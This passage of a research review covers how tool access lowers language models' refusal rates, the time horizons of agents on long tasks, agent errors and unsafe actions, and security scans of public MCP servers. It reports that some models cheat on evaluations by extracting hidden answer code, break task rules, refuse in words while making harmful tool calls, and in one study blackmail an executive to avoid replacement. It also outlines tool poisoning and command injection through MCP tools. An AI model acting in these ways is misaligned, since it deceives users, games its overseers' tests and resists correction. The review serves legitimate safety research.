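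| What accompanied the request | Average of eight models | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat instructions and no tools | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| A description of the model as an agent with tools, but no actual tools | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Tools, with an instruction to answer in prose | 77% | 55% | 87% |
| The same, plus a general instruction to act through tools where possible | 69% | 40% | 85% |
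| Tools, with an instruction to carry out the request using them | 53% | 10% | 78% |

Describing the model as an agent made little difference. Adding tools lowered the refusal rate by about 16 points on average, even though the request still told the model to answer in prose. Telling the model to act then lowered the rate by another 24 points. The tools alone accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, depending on the model.

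The scoring method also differed between the two conditions. In chat, a language model judged whether the answer was a refusal. With tools, a program checked whether the model had called one of the tools needed for the harmful task. A model that tried to comply but wrote an unusable tool call might therefore count as refusing, which would make the fall in refusals look too small.

In chat, the models refused between 23% and 61% of the harmless requests, even though Rodríguez and colleagues did not count answers that only said the model lacked the necessary tools as refusals. The models were evidently refusing many requests for reasons other than real harm, so some of the drop in refusals with tools may reflect less unnecessary caution rather than weaker safety.

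### The format of the tool list

In the most striking result, refusals fell from 58% to 3% when Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, moved the same harmful requests from a chat to an agent. (This is a different team from the Pan and colleagues who surveyed people building agents.) The result applies to one small model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and to requests from ToolSafety, a collection of tool-use scenarios, so it isn't an estimate for language models in general.

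The agent version added a description of the agent's role, instructions for calling tools, and the tool specifications (the entries in the tool list). To find out which part mattered most, the researchers measured how well the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A score of 100% means harmful requests always ranked above harmless ones, and 50% is no better than guessing.

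Llama scored 93% in chat, and the score barely changed when the researchers added the role description. It fell to 89% with the instructions for calling tools and 74% with the specifications. Two other small models showed the same pattern. The score was 92% with an equally long chat prompt padded with harmless text, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

The researchers then changed the specifications in two ways. Rewriting them as plain text, with the same information but no machine-readable structure, raised Llama's score from 74% to 89%. Keeping the structure but replacing the meaningful words with nonsense raised it only to 78%. The score seems to depend more on the format than on what the tools do. MCP tool lists have a similar structure, so the finding could apply to many real agents, though the researchers didn't test MCP.

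To test refusals directly rather than rely on an internal score, Pan and colleagues also altered Llama's internal activity to counteract the format's effect. Llama then refused 47.5% of harmful requests, up from 5%. Stronger alterations mostly produced unusable output. The increase in refusals is evidence that the format helps cause the failures, at least in this model.

### How the explanations fit together

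Context dilution can't explain all of these results. In the AgentHarm experiment, a model fails as soon as it calls a harmful tool, which can happen before any tool output has entered the conversation. Tool outputs may weaken refusal further as they accumulate during a long task, but something else must weaken it at the start.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the structured format weakens the internal signal behind refusal, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues stress that most of the information about harm survives. Their measurements differ less than these conclusions suggest. Both teams tested how well a measure built from Llama-3.1-8B's chats picked out harmful requests when tools were present. The score fell from 93% to 74% in one experiment and from 95% to 81% in the other, so the signal weakened but stayed well above chance.

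Rodríguez and colleagues also found that, among requests with similar internal harm scores, models refused less often when tools were present. The gap was widest for requests with the lowest scores. In effect, the presence of tools raised the harm score at which models refused.

The gap may come from how developers train models. Much refusal training uses written answers, while tool-use training repeatedly pairs structured lists of tools with taking action. Pan and colleagues suggest that a model may therefore treat such a list as a cue to act. But nobody has traced the gap to a particular stage of training.

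A small experiment suggests that refusing in writing and refusing to call tools are partly connected. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) trained seven models on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none involving tools. In three of the models, the rate of tool calls for harmful requests then fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, while the models still used the tool for nearly all harmless requests. In the other four, the training also damaged ordinary tool use, so the researchers couldn't tell whether refusal had carried over.

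### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

Before that training, Nawal and colleagues had studied when the same seven models call a tool. They gave each model 296 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public benchmark, along with the address of a relevant web page and a tool that could fetch it. The models fetched the page for between 8% and 90% of the requests.

In 33.6% of those cases, the model refused in words in the same message as the tool call. A user who saw only the text would think the model had declined. The tool in this experiment only read a page, but if it had been `send_email`, the email might have been sent despite the written refusal.

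A model can comply with a harmful request without calling the tool. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers from its own knowledge to almost two-thirds of the rest. Judged only by its tool calls, it would have seemed the safest of the seven models, but it gave harmful answers to 67% of all the requests.

Newer and larger models can also refuse in words while making a forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found such cases in all six models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found 219 cases even when the models had instructions to check that an action was authorized before calling any tool. They scored the words and the calls from the same runs, always with tools available, so the study does not compare chat with tool use, though later papers sometimes cite it as doing so. Most of the scenarios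 also used jailbreaks, so the results provide little evidence of how models respond to a plain harmful request.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared how models handled requests in finance, healthcare, education and law in chat and with tools. The tools could, for example, change a student's grade or start a bank transfer, and a program checked each call for forbidden actions. In chat, five open-weight models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests. With tools, each model made an unsafe call on between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat.

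That comparison is inexact because the researchers reworded the requests for each setting, and the versions with tools named particular tools. They also counted only unsafe calls as failures, so a model that had tools but gave a harmful answer in prose would pass. For three of the five models, unsafe calls with tools were rarer than failures to refuse in chat. Mistral-7B, for instance, failed to refuse 56.5% of harmful requests in chat but made unsafe calls for 35.4% of the versions with tools. The experiment shows that a refusal in chat does not reliably predict what a model will do with tools, but it does not show that tools made these models more harmful overall.

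### Why the effects range so widely

The four comparisons tested different models and counted different things:

| Experiment | Models | What counts as a failure | Effect of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | 11, including leading commercial models | A harmful written answer | Refusals fall by 2 to 13 points |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | 8 open-weight models | A call to a tool needed for the harmful task | Refusals fall by 16 to 84 points |
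| Pan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Not refusing the request | Refusals fall by 55 points |
| Gupta and colleagues | 5 open-weight models | An unsafe tool call | 10% to 52% of requests refused in chat lead to unsafe calls |

The drop in refusals varies widely between models, even within one experiment. With AgentHarm requests, refusals fell by 84 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 28 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Larger models don't always have smaller drops, though. Refusals fell by 67 points for Qwen3-32B and by 43 for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

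The choice of requests also limits how far a model's refusal rate can fall when it is given tools. In chat, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the AgentHarm requests but only 58% of the ToolSafety requests, so its refusal rate on ToolSafety could fall by at most 58 percentage points. With tools, it refused few requests from either source.

Prompts and scoring can change the result even when the model and benchmark stay the same. Rodríguez and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B with tools refused 54% of AgentHarm requests, while Pan and colleagues found that it refused 11%. The two teams used different prompts and different selections of requests. One team defined refusal by whether the model called a relevant tool, and the other by whether the agent refused.

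Gupta and colleagues also tested the effect of a short safety reminder. Among requests that Gemma-3-27B refused in chat, the reminder reduced the share that led to unsafe calls when the model had tools from 25% to 3%. For Qwen3-14B, the share fell only from 63% to 39%. A developer who tests an agent with one set of instructions therefore can't assume that the result will hold with another.

Some figures also count changes in only one direction. Gupta and colleagues started with the requests that a model had refused in chat, so they could find refusals that disappeared with tools but not new ones that appeared. On the benchmark where Claude Opus 4.7 lost 252 refusals and gained 107, a one-way count would show 252 failures rather than a net loss of 145 refusals.

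The wording of a request can matter as much as the tools. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the model had refused the same requests in chat. But people had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the result combines the effects of the browser and the new wording.

The largest drops in refusals were all in open-weight models, most of them small. Only the experiment with pictures measured refusals by leading commercial models with and without tools. Failures rose by about 2 to 5 points for the five commercial models in its main test and by 15 points for Gemini 3 Flash with Google's built-in tools. None of the tools in the main test could send a message or move money. The experiments don't show whether commercial models would refuse even less often with tools that can take such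 actions, as the open-weight models did, or whether their developers' training would prevent it.

### From a tool call to a finished task

A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to do what the user wants. The share of harmful requests that an agent completes is the share it attempts multiplied by its success rate on those attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds at 20% of the harmful tasks it attempts. If its refusal rate falls from 90% to 50%, it will complete 10% of harmful requests instead of 2%. A more capable agent that still refuses 90% of them but succeeds at 80% of the rest would complete 8%, almost as many.

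The models whose refusal rates fall the most may therefore not be the most dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B attempts nearly everything in these tests, but a model of its size may fail to complete a fraud that takes dozens of steps. A small fall in refusals could matter more in a model that can carry out all the steps.

None of these comparisons reports how many multi-step harmful tasks the agents completed. Pan and colleagues report "harmful execution" for 95% of requests before they altered Llama's internal activity, but they use the term to mean that the model wrote a valid harmful tool call, whether or not it finished the task. Gupta and colleagues gave their models no planning system or memory, so they tested a single decision more than the ability to carry out a project.

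Nawal and colleagues came closest to measuring a completion rate. They checked what the models wrote after fetching a web page for a harmful request. On average, 74.5% of the answers were harmful, or 59.5% under a stricter standard. Among three commercial models, the share ranged from 36.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 77.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But each task needed only one page and one written answer, and the judges scored whether the answer was harmful, not whether it would have worked.

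AgentHarm scores completion separately from refusal, and Cartagena and Teixeira quote its finding that a model may refuse only after it has already run several tools. An agent that stops halfway may already have done some of the harm, even if the offender doesn't get what he wanted.

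## Experiments on error in long tasks

Agents can also fail or do damage when nobody attacks them and the user means well. Researchers have measured failure much more thoroughly than damage. The best agents now complete some software tasks that would take a person a week, but they still fail at some that would take a person half an hour. These results don't measure how often agents cause damage while working on a task.

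### Time horizons

METR usually measures how well agents handle long tasks by their time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each task to an agent several times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the time at which the curve predicts an 80% chance.

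METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A user who wanted it to succeed four times out of five, rather than half the time, would have had to choose tasks about a tenth as long.

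### Why the gap is so wide

If an agent fails at a constant rate, as Ord first assumed, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is its 50% horizon. Setting this chance to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *t* = *h* × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32*h*. For Claude Opus 4.5, *h* is 289 minutes, so the 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes.

GPT-5's figures, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on to readers of the forum LessWrong, have a similar but smaller gap:

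| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.5 had more than twice GPT-5's 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

Claude Opus 4.5 failed 20% of 27-minute tasks. With a constant failure rate per minute, it would have failed about 6%. Agents may fail mostly early in a task, but Zhao showed that a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent lacks a skill needed for one in five half-hour tasks and always completes the rest. It succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks without ever making a random mistake. If it also lacks the skills for half of all five-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is five hours. Its failures depend on which skills a task needs, so no failure rate per minute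 would describe it.

Real agents fall between the two cases. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the tasks that had mixed results.

The 80% figure also depends on the shape of the curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of the time humans take. The curve is symmetrical, so a low 80% horizon goes with a long 20% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 20% horizon would be about 52 hours, compared with 11 hours under a constant failure rate. METR's original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, too few to show which estimate is more accurate.

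OpenAI's record of its own researchers' work also suggests a mixture of easy and hard tasks. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026; roughly, "OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"), agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length would have cut 46% to about 21%. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs the models.

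### Newer values and METR's warnings

In January 2026, METR (2026) announced a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose to 320 minutes. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the choice of tasks and to random variation between runs. The new estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 has a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

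Even the larger set is no longer enough to measure newer models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

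Agents can also cheat by exploiting a flaw in the test or using a forbidden method. METR (2026), in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, found that this OpenAI model's horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

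METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. The November update therefore includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of these tests useful.

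The gap between tests and ordinary work may be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate that agents complete 80% of real research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results would be 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR's testers start without knowing the project, so they may need up to ten times as long as an expert who works on it every day. That would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. OpenAI's figure is only approximate because Naam adjusted it upwards to allow for vague requests and faulty tools.

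### Success every time, and partial success

A firm that uses an agent for the same kind of work every day needs to know whether the agent will succeed each time, which an average success rate doesn't show. An agent that averages 50% might have an even chance on every task, or it might always complete half the tasks and never the others. In the first case, it would complete a given task five times in a row only 3% of the time, but in the second, it would do so for half the tasks.

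Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests agents on questions about real spreadsheets and reports. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts. Its average accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the remaining questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. The higher average could cause a financial analyst more trouble, because the analyst would soon learn not to ask the kind of question an agent always gets wrong, but might trust an agent that is right four times out of five for months before its first serious mistake.

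Scoring makes a similar difference. Suppose an agent prepares ten reports, each with ten requirements, and misses one requirement in every report. It scores 90% with partial credit, but zero if only complete reports count. Whether the missed requirements matter depends on the work.

Even the best agents score low on tests that require them to complete a whole task. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test made up of long tasks in 11 fields, with a limit of eight hours per task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) (roughly, "The best AI agent couldn't get past 12% in a new test") reports that the top scorer, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters blocked some of the work in other fields, so the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra understate their ability. Hong's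 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes a smaller test in which six models attempted real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

### Wrong tools and wrong arguments

An agent can choose the wrong tool, or choose the right one and give it the wrong arguments. It can often recover if it notices. To measure recovery, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, took records of agents at work, cut each one off partway through and added a faulty tool call at the end. The agent then had to continue from there. The table shows how many percentage points this took off the share of tasks completed:

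| Model | Wrong tool | Missing argument | Wrong argument name | Wrong argument value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1, 70B | 8.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| InternLM2.5, 7B | 7.5 | 13.0 | 17.0 | 23.3 |

Qwen2.5 recovered almost completely from a wrong tool or a missing argument but often failed after a wrong value. A larger model didn't help much, as the 7B version still lost 13.6 points to wrong values. Wrong values are probably harder to recover from because a missing argument usually produces an error message, whereas a wrong value can produce a normal reply. If the bookkeeper's assistant calls `find_invoices` with "Harrow Print" instead of "Harrow Paper", and the firm has a supplier of that name, the server will return a real invoice from the wrong company.

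Xiong and colleagues conclude that most errors in arguments cut success by more than 12 points, but only 8 of the 27 drops they measured for such errors were that large, and all 8 were in open-weight models. These models are now old, and newer ones may recover better. The experiment measures only what happens after a mistake, so it doesn't show how often agents make one.

### Tools that get in each other's way

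Adding tools can make an agent more capable. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate desktop software by looking at the screen and clicking. When the agents could also call MCP tools, OpenAI's o3 completed 20.4% of the tasks within 15 steps, up from 8.3%. Claude Sonnet 4, with a limit of 50 steps, improved only from 40.1% to 43.3%. Combining tools was much harder than using one. Of the tasks suited to four rounds of tool calls, Claude Sonnet 4 completed none by clicking alone and 16.7% with the tools.

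Tools that work well separately can also interfere with each other. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* gives the example of an agent that can reach GitHub through a browser, a command line or an MCP server. If the agent switches to a different version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old one. The agent may then edit the wrong version, even though each tool worked correctly.

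Microsoft surveyed 1,470 MCP servers and found several other sources of trouble:

- **Names.** The survey found 775 tools whose names clashed with those of other tools, and 32 servers offered a tool called `search`.
- **Length of the list.** Most servers had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256. OpenAI advises developers to aim for fewer than 20 at a time, so a user who connects several servers can easily exceed that.
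- **Length of the replies.** The median tool returned 98 tokens, the fragments of text that models process, but one returned an average of 557,766. That is more than GPT-5 could read at once.
- **Hidden errors.** Of 5,983 replies that servers hadn't marked as errors, GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 (59%) described one. One search tool reported its failure as "error: job".

Hidden errors are the most worrying, because an agent needs clear feedback to notice that something has gone wrong. But the 59% figure is probably too high for servers in normal use, because Microsoft tested the servers automatically, often without the required login, using test calls written by a model.

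The survey describes the conditions for interference but doesn't measure how much harm it does. Microsoft cites another study in which a large number of tools cut some models' performance, by 85% in the worst case. Microsoft expects newer models to be less affected.

### Damage to well-meaning users

None of these experiments measured damage, but *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) did. Its 356 tasks ran in a closed environment with a real command line, browser and file system, along with copies of websites for sharing files and managing code. Each task contained a hazard, such as an access key that the agent might expose. A program checked for damage afterwards, and GPT-4.1 reviewed the record of the agent's actions for unsafe ones that hadn't succeeded.

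Seven models behaved unsafely in 49% to 73% of the runs in which they reached the hazard. Those figures combine runs with well-meaning users, malicious users and malicious colleagues. When the user meant well and nobody else was involved, the range was 50% to 86%. In one task, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a program's code. The program worked, but anyone who could read the code could use the key.

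Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of cases with a malicious user and 85.7% with a well-meaning one. Its training to refuse harmful requests evidently didn't help it detect danger in ordinary ones.

The rates don't apply to everyday work, because the researchers designed each task around an easy but unsafe solution. GPT-4.1 also missed many unsafe runs. In a sample of GPT-4o's runs, it labelled 36% unsafe, while human experts labelled 72%. The real rates on these tasks could therefore be higher than published.

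### Mistakes, exceeded instructions and pursued goals

An agent can do something its user never wanted for at least three reasons, and the same damage can result from any of them.

One is a mistake, in which the agent tries to do what the user asked and gets it wrong. For example, GPT-4o exposed the access key when the user wanted a working program and nothing in the request called for making the key readable.

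An agent exceeds its instructions when it uses a method that the user has ruled out or never authorized. In one of METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer instead of solving the problem. Tamindir reports that in GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials. A broken rule could be anything from an attack on the wrong computer to a file saved in the wrong place, so the figure doesn't measure how often models caused serious harm.

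An agent can also pursue a goal at somebody else's expense. In one study, a model in a simulated company blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. In a separate study, *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) examined when models make this kind of choice. They made the model choose between doing harm and losing its goal, and presented this choice in several forms. The simplest was a short question with two possible answers. In the most complex, the model had to discover the conflict by using tools to read a simulated mailbox.

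Jaipersaud and Creager tested only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open-weight model. It was more likely to do harm when the goal was important and less likely when the harm was severe. Those two factors explained more than half the variation between conflicts that the researchers held out for testing. Harmful actions were more common when the model had to respond with a tool call instead of ordinary text, and rarer when it had to discover the conflict.

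The researchers split the harmful-action rate into how often the model reached a decision and how often that decision was harmful. Harmful actions were rare in the simulated environments mostly because the model didn't reach a decision, so the low rate in the mailbox doesn't mean that the model refused. If an agent reaches a decision in 10% of runs and chooses harm in half of those, its harmful-action rate is 5%. A more competent agent with the same preferences that reached a decision in 80% of runs would have a rate of 40%.

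### Whether better agents do less harm

A more capable agent should make fewer mistakes on any given task. But it also gets further into tasks where it can do damage, and people give it longer tasks and watch it less closely.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues' results show how the first two effects can offset each other. Multiplying the share of runs that reached the hazard by the share of those that were unsafe gives the share of all runs that were unsafe:

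| Model | Reached the hazard | Unsafe among those, judged by GPT-4.1 | Unsafe among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 66% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 53% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 60% | 51% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 49% | 30% |

GPT-5 was 13 points safer than GPT-4o once it faced a hazard, but only about 2 points safer overall, because it reached hazards more often. Among runs that reached the hazard, the program that checked for actual damage detected it in 52% of runs with GPT-5, compared with 33% for GPT-4o, and in 49% with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 33% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer models may be better at completing unsafe actions. However, all five older models scored between 32% and 33% on this check, a suspiciously narrow range, so a difference in how the researchers ran it may also have contributed.

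Growth in use can outweigh gains in reliability. The Russian report on OpenAI's agents says that the time agents work for each researcher has increased elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per day. Since March, the failure rate on two- to four-hour tasks has fallen from 77% to 54%. If both changes covered the same period and the mix of tasks stayed the same, the number of failed tasks would have grown about eightfold. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, which is too many for one person to watch closely.

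Most of OpenAI's failed tasks probably wasted time and money but did no further harm. Total harm could even have fallen if newer agents avoided the few most harmful errors. But greater capability seems to reduce unsafe behaviour per task only modestly, while use is growing several times over, so total harm is more likely to be rising than falling. This conclusion is tentative because the best evidence on unsafe behaviour comes from 2025 models and artificial tasks.

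A better answer would need counts of lasting damage, not just failures, from successive models on the same long tasks. It would also need companies' records of how many tasks their agents carried out, how many actions a person checked first, and how often somebody had to repair the result.

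## Scans of public tool servers

An agent that makes no mistakes can still do harm if the server behind one of its tools is faulty. Researchers look for faulty servers by reading the source code of public MCP servers, contacting servers running on the internet, and comparing successive versions of the same server. The share of servers they report as flawed ranges from under 1% to about two-thirds, largely because they examine different servers and count different things as flaws.

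### Old flaws and new ones

Most of the flaws can occur in any web software. In command injection, a program copies outside text into an instruction to the operating system, so a specially written file name can run an attacker's command. In path traversal, a file path leads out of the folder the program is supposed to stay in. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker can't reach directly, such as one inside a company's network.

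Other flaws, especially tool poisoning, exist only because a model reads what the server supplies. In one variant of tool poisoning, the "rug pull", a server becomes malicious after the user has come to trust it.

Agents also give attackers another way to exploit long-known flaws. An attacker who can't contact a server directly may be able to write text that leads an agent to send the server a harmful argument.

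### Reading source code

For *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025), Hasan, Li and colleagues collected 1,899 open-source servers in March 2025 from Anthropic's own list and from GitHub. They used SonarQube, a standard program for finding faults in code, to look for general vulnerabilities, and a scanner made for MCP to look for tool poisoning. They report general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%.

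These percentages may be based on fewer than 1,899 servers. The team removed projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars, which left 583, and ran the MCP scanner on only a sample. A rate of 7.2% would mean about 137 flawed servers out of 1,899, but only 42 out of 583. To check the results, the researchers had three language models sort the findings into types and reviewed random samples by hand.

A scanner that only reads code can flag a line that looks dangerous but that no attacker could exploit. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) address this by carrying out the attack. Their program first traces whether a tool's argument can reach a dangerous operation without passing a safety check. It then runs the server in a test environment, connects an agent to it and keeps rewording a prompt until the attack has a visible effect.

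One of the flaws was in bytebot, a popular program that lets an agent operate a desktop. Its tool for writing files inserted the file path into a system command, so a request to save a file could give an attacker full control of the container the program ran in. Agents sometimes hindered these attacks. With another server, the model kept correcting the unusual punctuation that the attack needed, and passed the text on unchanged only after seven rounds of rewording.

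VIPER-MCP scanned 39,884 code repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, which affected at most 0.27% of the repositories. It raised no false alarms on 130 servers that two experts had judged free of such flaws, while two other scanners wrongly flagged 24.6% and 43.1% of them.

The true rate is probably higher than 0.27%. VIPER-MCP checks only for command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery, and it doesn't count tools that are meant to run commands. Sun and colleagues report that it also missed 10 of 130 servers with known flaws (7.7%), but VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130. If it found all 67 again, its ten misses all came from the other 63, a miss rate of 16%.

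Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, covered more types of flaw but didn't try to exploit them. He searched the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry for 31 suspicious patterns, then checked 294 of the results by hand. Only 56% were real, and the share varied widely by type:

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Flags that were real | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without a login | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
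| Accepts any version of a package it depends on | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Fetches any web address it receives | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Command or code injection | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Gives itself overly broad permissions | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
| Handles passwords or keys insecurely | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
| Passes the caller's login token to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |

The corrected estimate is the share of servers flagged multiplied by the share of flags that were real. For command injection, it is about a sixth of the share flagged. Overall, 11.14% of servers had at least one high-severity flag, or about 7.6% after correction. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for flaws the scanner missed, and it depends on one person's judgement of which flags were real.

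The security company TrendAI reports much higher rates. In *Stars Don't Save You*, an AI-assisted audit of 9,695 servers flagged 5,832, or 60%. However, 3,573 of those were flagged only because they didn't require a login. TrendAI leaves them out of its main count, which reduces the rate to 23%.

Even 23% may be far too high, judging by an earlier sweep that Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes. An AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second agent removed obvious hallucinations, leaving just over 15,000. An agent built on a different model then checked a random sample of 2,287 and accepted only 438 (19%), which people still had to review. TrendAI gives no false-positive rate for the issues in its later count. It also sells products that inspect MCP traffic, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

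### Probing live servers

Source code doesn't show how somebody has set up a server, so Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, 2026) searched for servers using two search engines that index machines connected to the internet. They sent each candidate an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 99 were MCP servers.

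Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without a login. Another 29% required a fixed key, and 30.45% used OAuth, the login procedure that MCP recommends.

Zhou and colleagues sampled servers that required no login, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one gave access to a company's internal customer database. Anyone could have read more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or office addresses. An attacker could have called the server's tool directly, without using a language model.

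Servers that use OAuth can also be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. The most common flaws, in 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new application register itself with a login service. The 119 servers don't represent all 2,428 that used OAuth, because the researchers tested only servers that offered this kind of registration and had to leave out 316 that were behind strict company access controls.

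Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went further and called the tools. He found 640 live servers in July 2026 and ran a full set of tests on 414 of them, using harmless versions of known attacks. After checking the strongest results by hand, he reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' developers.

The evidence for these findings varies in strength. One server's document search returned far more text when the search term contained a database command, which is good evidence that the server ran the command. Another server took 11.9 seconds to respond, instead of 0.3, when Padilla told it to fetch an internal cloud address that can supply access keys. He concludes that the server could reach the address, but a request that failed by timing out would also have been slow.

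Padilla's most prominent figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. This is easy to misread as the share without any login, but a server without OAuth may still require a key. The two surveys look quite different when they are compared on both measures:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 70% of 7,973 | 92% of 414 |
| No credentials of any kind | 41% of 7,973 | 23% of 464 |

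Padilla's servers did worse on OAuth but better on credentials in general. The two teams found their servers in different ways, and Padilla excluded from his tests any server that answered his first message with an authentication error, which removed some of the best-protected servers and probably raised the 92% figure.

Padilla also counted 687 tools that offered to run system commands without requiring credentials. One server can offer several such tools, so the number of servers is smaller. He identified the tools from their names, descriptions and inputs, and sent them only harmless test commands.

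Padilla and Kraishan blame default settings more than attackers. According to Padilla, the easiest way to set up an MCP server on the web produces one with no login. Kraishan kept finding the same few settings, such as one that lets a server accept connections from any network. A developer who tries out a server on her own laptop may not notice the problem until she moves it to a public host.

### Servers that change after approval

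A user who connects a server approves it as it is that day. Kraishan used the registry's records to check whether servers changed later. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or address.

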